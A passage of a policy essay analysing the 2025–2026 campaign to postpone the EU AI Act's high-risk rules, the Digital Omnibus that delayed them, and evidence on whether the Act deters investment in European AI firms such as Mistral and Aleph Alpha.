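The case for delaying the high-risk rules grew stronger over the summer because the standards were still missing. Several governments had already raised the issue before the letter. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, according to the think tank CEPA, and a Czech deputy minister wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act not yet in force. Spain's digital minister was more guarded and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks".

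In October Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, openly backed a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of the missing standards, "It's our fault if we're not ready." Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal among the other supporters and describes the Commission as still reluctant.

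On 19 November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. At first it wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on a later Commission decision. The German AI Association (2026), which supported a delay and had signed the July letter, welcomed the proposal in a paper of 13 March 2026 as a "necessary corrective" for start-ups and smaller companies. But it objected that these companies could not plan around a start date that the Commission had yet to decide.

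Parliament and the Council agreed on fixed dates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later. The table compares the original dates with the letter's request and the outcome, as set out in the independent online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

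| Duties | Original date | Date under a two-year pause | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The letter mentions only the August 2026 date for high-risk uses, so the requested date in the last row is based on the assumption that the pause would have applied to regulated products too. Companies got 16 of the 24 months they wanted for high-risk uses and, on that assumption, 12 of 24 for products.

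They got no delay for models. The guide lists the model duties among the provisions that the Omnibus left in place, and the European Commission had already noted in its proposal that these duties applied. The official reason for the delay doesn't fit models either. In the second recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards for high-risk systems, national authorities and testing arrangements were late.

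The letter had also called for simpler rules, and the Omnibus included some. Manufacturers may gain most from a narrower definition of a "safety component", the kind of part that can make the AI in a machine or vehicle high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The law also extends the lower maximum fines for small companies to somewhat larger companies, and weakens the duty to train staff to use AI. But it tightens other rules. It bans AI systems for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers to investigate and fine companies.

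### The dispute over the delay

Civil society groups opposed any delay from the start. In EDRi's *Open letter* (9 July 2025), 52 experts and organisations urged the Commission to enforce the Act instead of reopening it. In spring 2026, 40 groups repeated the demand in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. They complained that the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessment, and that people would not be protected in time from high-risk AI such as biometric identification or software used in schools.

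The July 2025 letter doesn't discuss this drawback. A job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in early 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised, and can do nothing to prepare for the gap. Olsen answered that rules protect nobody if companies have no way to comply with them. She was probably right about the more technical requirements, such as accuracy testing, but less convincing about duties that a company can largely meet without a standard, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the software.

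Some of the critics would have accepted a short delay. In *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner and Hallensleben write that a few more months for the high-risk rules "might even be imperative", but that a long suspension would be a major strategic error. Both knew the problem well. Zenner said that Axel Voss, the MEP he works for, had joined others in warning during the trilogue that the deadlines were too tight, and Hallensleben chairs the European committee that is writing the standards. They would rather have given smaller companies practical help, such as checklists and a single EU office for advice. Lawmakers eventually granted 16 months, which was longer than the few months the two had considered but shorter than the two years in the letter.

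Zenner and Hallensleben also feared that a long delay would prolong the legal uncertainty for European companies. There was already some evidence for this. Virkkunen said in June 2025 that the debate had made companies less willing to prepare. After a round table that September, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called the idea of a pause a "vicious circle" because it could lead governments to delay appointing their regulators, according to Stieffatre. The July signatories also complained of uncertainty, and their campaign probably added to it for a while. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, however, told Andrews that a pause could help everyone, as long as companies kept working towards compliance.

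The most political objection was that Europe was giving in to the United States. Washington had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcing the Act, and Zenner and Hallensleben warned against making the Act a bargaining chip in trade talks. A motion in the Austrian Parliament cites research by LobbyControl that traces many proposals in the wider Digital Omnibus package to Microsoft, Meta and Google. An American investment firm also led the European campaign, which doesn't help zu Fürstenberg's case. But a delay that suits American companies can still be sensible, since the standards were late and the Danish and Czech ministers had their own reasons for wanting more time.

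### Did the letter make a difference?

The Commission first refused a pause and then, four and a half months after the letter, proposed one for the high-risk rules. The proposal may not have been due to zu Fürstenberg's letter, because the idea was older. Virkkunen had raised it four weeks before the letter, and the signatories write that they "welcome recent discussions" about postponing the Act. The recital explaining the delay refers to consultations with stakeholders without naming any.

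The outcome also resembles Virkkunen's remark in June more closely than the letter. She had spoken of postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late, and lawmakers did just that. They did not grant the letter's further requests for a pause for models and a delay of two full years. The letter may still have made it easier for the Commission to change its mind, because the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and ASML could present a delay as good for European industry in a way that Meta could not. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and with so many governments and companies pushing for a delay, the Commission might well have proposed the same one without the letter.

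## Does regulation hold back European AI? Testing the argument

The two letters depend on the economic claim that EU rules are holding back European AI. Zu Fürstenberg has explained her view of Europe's economy at greater length elsewhere, and there she describes regulation as only one problem among several.

### Her wider argument

She thinks that Europe can win in applied AI, meaning AI used in factories, hospitals, banks and armies. The fullest version of this argument is General Catalyst's *An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), which her firm published for the launch of the EU AI Champions Initiative, with a foreword by her. According to the report, Europe missed the consumer internet because many languages and cultures divided its market, while American and Chinese companies could grow large at home. Industrial AI should suit Europe better because its manufacturers know their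 fields well and have large stores of data that nobody else has. AI also adapts easily to different languages and national rules, so a divided market is less of a handicap.

She argues much the same in her book with the journalist Inge Kloepfer, *Wie gut wir sind, zeigt sich in Krisenzeiten* (roughly "How good we are shows in times of crisis", 2025). In an interview that the publisher released with the book, she says it is quite possible that three of the world's ten largest technology companies will be European by 2040. A few months earlier, she had given Lewin the same goal with a ten-year deadline. In February 2025, she told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) that Europe should aim to win the global AI race because progress alone was not enough.

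The economic case in the General Catalyst report relies heavily on estimates by the consultancy McKinsey. The headline figure is a productivity gain of up to 3 percent a year until 2030, but this depends on speed. If companies adopt AI quickly, and all the working hours it saves go into other productive work, productivity could grow by up to 3.1 percent a year. If they adopt it late, the figure is at most 0.3 percent. (The report is careless with another estimate, the yearly value that generative AI could add, which is €575 billion in the text and $575 billion in the chart.)

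These gains are the same whoever built the AI, so her case for European models rests on sovereignty. She argues that Europe shouldn't depend on foreign companies for a technology that its industry and armed forces will need. In an interview with Dümler and Lüber (2025) for *AI made in Europe*, the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok also said that Europe needs its own models to avoid such dependence. She credited Mistral's success partly to models that customers can run on their own computers. The economist Monika Schnitzer told FAZ (2026) that Europe has 5 percent of the world's computing capacity but 20 percent of its economic output, and that more capacity of its own would make it more sovereign. A European model that runs in an American company's data centre provides only part of the sovereignty that zu Fürstenberg wants.

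The same goes for a European company with American owners. US venture firms increasingly lead the large, late funding rounds of European AI companies, according to *The startup paradox*, a report by Prosus, a technology investor whose chief executive signed the 2025 letter. Zu Fürstenberg herself responded to Europe's shortage of capital by merging her firm with an American one. American funding gives European companies the money they need to grow, but it also increases American ownership of them.

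### How much of this concerns regulation

The General Catalyst report ends with five sets of recommendations to the European Commission. The first covers the AI Act and other technology laws, and the other four cover data sharing, investment and talent, infrastructure, and public trust and skills. Those four also raise regulatory problems, but mostly of a different kind, such as slow permits for connecting data centres to the power grid, or unclear privacy rules that make it hard for hospitals to pool patient data. A two-year pause of the AI Act would not have sped up the permits or clarified the privacy rules.

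According to the report, Europe fell behind in technology before it developed a "bias towards regulation", which was a defensive reaction to that failure.

In the interview about her book, zu Fürstenberg says that Europe needs more capital and closer ties between established companies and start-ups, but above all a change of mindset. She quotes one of her founders, who told her that Europeans have everything they need and only stand in their own way. Regulation doesn't come up in the interview or in the extract the publisher released with it. She does seem to have views on it in the book, since the family website, House of Fürstenberg, lists "less bureaucracy" as one of its goals. When Lewin asked her what would help more companies succeed like Helsing, she described the German army's slow purchasing process, which requires approval from the military and then from parliament.

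Zu Fürstenberg's complaint about the single market is partly an argument for an AI Act. General Catalyst objects that a start-up must comply with 27 different regimes to sell across the EU, and an EU-wide law is the usual remedy for this. The problem is that member states may supervise and penalise companies differently under the same Act, which is a reason to centralise enforcement. Suspending the Act wouldn't solve this and could tempt governments to pass their own laws in the meantime.

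The report recommends that model developers provide "appropriate documentation" and that regulators focus on specific applications. The Act already comes close to this for all but the most powerful models. On models, General Catalyst asked for less regulation in 2025 than zu Fürstenberg and her co-signatories had accepted in 2023, when they wrote that safety testing must be enforced.

### What compliance costs and who pays

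She makes four claims about the Act itself: complying is expensive, young firms suffer most, capital and companies leave as a result, and a delay would help. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In September and October 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with companies, associations and civil society groups, and a workshop with 15 participants. They sorted the interview statements into themes they identified while reading the transcripts.

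The study has ties to both of zu Fürstenberg's campaigns. Philipp Hacker signed the 2023 letter, and Robert Kilian signed the 2025 letter for the German AI Association, according to the list on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website. The association also supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. But Jana Costas was responsible for the interview findings, Hacker had called for stricter testing of models in 2023, and the study quotes opponents of a delay at length. The method is a bigger limitation than these ties. The researchers picked participants to cover a range of views, which is a good way to discover what problems exist but can't show how common they are.

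The companies complained a great deal about duplicated work. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, overlaps by about 90 percent with existing German rules on bank risk management. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, didn't mind registering its AI systems but objected to keeping "20 or 50 required documents" up to date. Others were less concerned. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, which makes recruitment software and expects the high-risk rules to affect it, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said Empion had always documented its systems as part of good engineering.

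N26 has a good argument for merging two sets of paperwork. But a 90 percent overlap suggests that the Act requires little of a bank that it wasn't already doing. None of the companies quoted on costs gives a figure. Hacker cited an estimate of roughly 1 percent of development costs in 2023, but that was for foundation models, which are very expensive to train. It can't simply be applied to a start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's model.

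The claim that small firms suffer most has better support, because much of the cost is fixed. Julia Hoxha, the head of the health technology company Zana, said that a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". That officer would be a tenth of the staff at a ten-person company but a negligible share at SAP. Small firms also often struggle to work out which rules apply to them, according to *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper from the same project. They may also lose customers to larger rivals. Jungheinrich thought big providers such as Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously, but saw "major deficits" among smaller ones.

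Some of the complaints were exaggerated. Zerhusen said that compliance was virtually impossible for smaller companies because the Act was about a thousand pages long, but the official text has 144. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's clear definitions give the legal certainty and consumer trust that small firms need to innovate. But it wanted enforcement to wait until standards were ready, as well as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out compliance under a regulator's supervision.

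This evidence supports exemptions, templates and public advice for small firms. The signatories of the 2025 letter went further, asking for simpler rules for start-ups and "large established companies alike", although a company like Airbus can easily afford a regulatory officer.

### Whether capital and companies leave

The evidence that regulation drives investors away is thin. Hacker and colleagues report that interviewees expected compliance costs and legal uncertainty to make AI start-ups less attractive to investors. But they give no example, sum or quotation to support this, although they quote interviewees at length on most other subjects. They don't list moving abroad among the effects. They have better evidence that the Act makes companies cautious. Some companies avoid high-risk products, and several reported that customers hesitate to buy AI because they don't know what the law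 allows. A start-up could lose revenue this way, and eventually investors, without anyone leaving Europe.

In February 2025, half a year after the Act entered into force, General Catalyst itself wrote that early-stage investment in Europe "now stand[s] at levels similar to the United States". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 warning that investors might withdraw, which was mainly about young companies. The shortage zu Fürstenberg describes is in the later rounds, when companies need hundreds of millions.

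Total investment has grown too. Venture capital for European AI companies rose sharply in 2025, the year the duties for models took effect. In November 2026 the venture firm Atomico put investment in all European start-ups at $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026).

These figures rule out a general flight of capital, but they can't show that the Act does no harm, because investment might have grown even faster without it. Atomico also named the concentration of capital as a problem. A few huge rounds could keep the total high while small firms, for which compliance is hardest, struggle. A better test would compare European start-ups in fields that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, with similar start-ups in fields that it barely regulates. If the first group lost investors after 2024 and the second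 did not, zu Fürstenberg would have a much stronger case.

European AI companies still raise far less money than American ones. In September 2025 Anthropic raised more than six times as much as Mistral. Both companies have the same duties under the AI Act, so those duties are unlikely to explain the difference. Larger American funds and a larger home market are more plausible reasons, and zu Fürstenberg stresses both.

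### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

The histories of Europe's two best-known model developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, also suggest that factors other than the Act mattered more. Aleph Alpha's November 2023 funding round was large for Germany but small next to the tens of billions available to the leading American developers, and the company stopped competing to build large general models. In April 2026 it agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses. Mistral, the younger company, kept raising larger sums.

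| Date | State of the AI Act | Aleph Alpha | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts strict rules for models | – | Raises €105 million |
| November and December 2023 | Negotiators agree on lighter duties for most models | Announces more than $500 million | Raises €385 million |
| June 2024 | Act about to enter into force | – | Raises about €600 million |
| September 2025 | Duties for models in effect since August | – | Raises €1.7 billion |
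| April 2026 | Duties for models in effect | Agrees to merge with Cohere | – |
| September 2026 | High-risk rules postponed, duties for models unchanged | – | Raises €3 billion |

Mistral raised about four fifths of this money after the Act's duties for AI models took effect. The Act can hardly explain why Mistral prospered while Aleph Alpha did not, because it applied to both. Aleph Alpha's founder had said the final text was fine, and merging with a Canadian company doesn't exempt Aleph Alpha from the Act in Europe.

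Comparing two companies can't settle the question, however. Nobody knows how much Mistral would have raised without the Act. It grew during a worldwide AI boom and had the French president's support, and its investors may have expected Brussels to soften the law. The comparison also leaves out the companies regulation would be most likely to hurt, those that gave up early or were never founded.

### Whether a delay would help

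Several companies in the Bertelsmann study wanted more time. A small legal technology company pointed out that standards finished around August 2026 would be useless for duties starting that month. SAP said it wouldn't let its teams relax during a delay and would use the time to learn what regulators expected.

Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, thought a delay would ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He also expected authorities to be lenient and short of staff at first, so companies would get a grace period anyway. Under a formal grace period, authorities couldn't pursue even deliberate and serious violations.

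A delay may also be unfair to companies that prepared on time. Zerhusen complained that those who took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage, because they had spent money on compliance while others ignored the law and nobody enforced it. Postponing the rules prolongs this disadvantage. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, was sceptical of any postponement but suggested that authorities could be lenient with small and medium-sized companies for the first two years. His suggestion fits the evidence on costs better than a pause for everyone, though it wouldn't help a large manufacturer that is also waiting for standards.

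It is too soon to tell whether the postponement of the high-risk rules has helped European companies to compete.

### Her financial interest

Zu Fürstenberg's financial interest in lighter rules doesn't make her argument false, but it matters more for some parts than for others. Anyone can check that the standards were late, while readers mostly have to take an investor's word for her warnings about what investors will do. Her firm's conduct is better evidence of that than her letters, and the firm kept buying shares in Mistral.

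Her financial interest also extends beyond the AI Act. General Catalyst wants governments to set aside large procurement budgets for "emerging AI leaders", and recommends "risk-absorbing measures" that would help venture capital firms and others finance fast-growing AI companies. Several of the partnerships it presents as models for Europe involve Mistral or Helsing, both of which it partly owns. Government contracts could be worth more to these companies than lighter regulation, especially to Helsing, whose military products are exempt from the Act. The proposals may still be good policy, since a government that wants European suppliers has to buy from some of them, but they deserve at least as much suspicion as her views on the AI Act.

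### The harm that the rules are meant to prevent

A more serious objection is that zu Fürstenberg counts the costs of the rules but says very little about the harm they might prevent. Both letters accept some regulation, and the 2023 letter even accepts safety testing, but neither compares the cost of checking a medical device or hiring program with the harm a faulty one could do to people. Without that comparison, evidence of high compliance costs can't show that those costs are excessive.

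General Catalyst recommends that regulation address "real harms, rather than hypothetical risks". This is sensible advice against rules based on far-fetched scenarios, but testing before release is meant to find dangers that have not yet caused harm.

The report does mention one economic benefit of regulation, which is that European rules can create trust. This may help companies sell AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and energy, where mistakes can have serious consequences. There isn't much evidence for this yet, and the hesitant customers in the Bertelsmann study suggest that unclear rules can have the opposite effect. Still, if General Catalyst is right about trust, some of what companies spend on compliance should help them sell AI later.

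One case from the study shows how hard it can be to separate the cost of a rule from its benefit. A European AI company complained that American firms would fully automate their performance reviews within two years, while European ones would keep large personnel departments because the EU wants a human involved. The company argued that managers' ratings are subjective too, so European employees are no better off. It may be right, but someone would have to compare the software's mistakes with the managers' to find out. The Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems would help provide the data.
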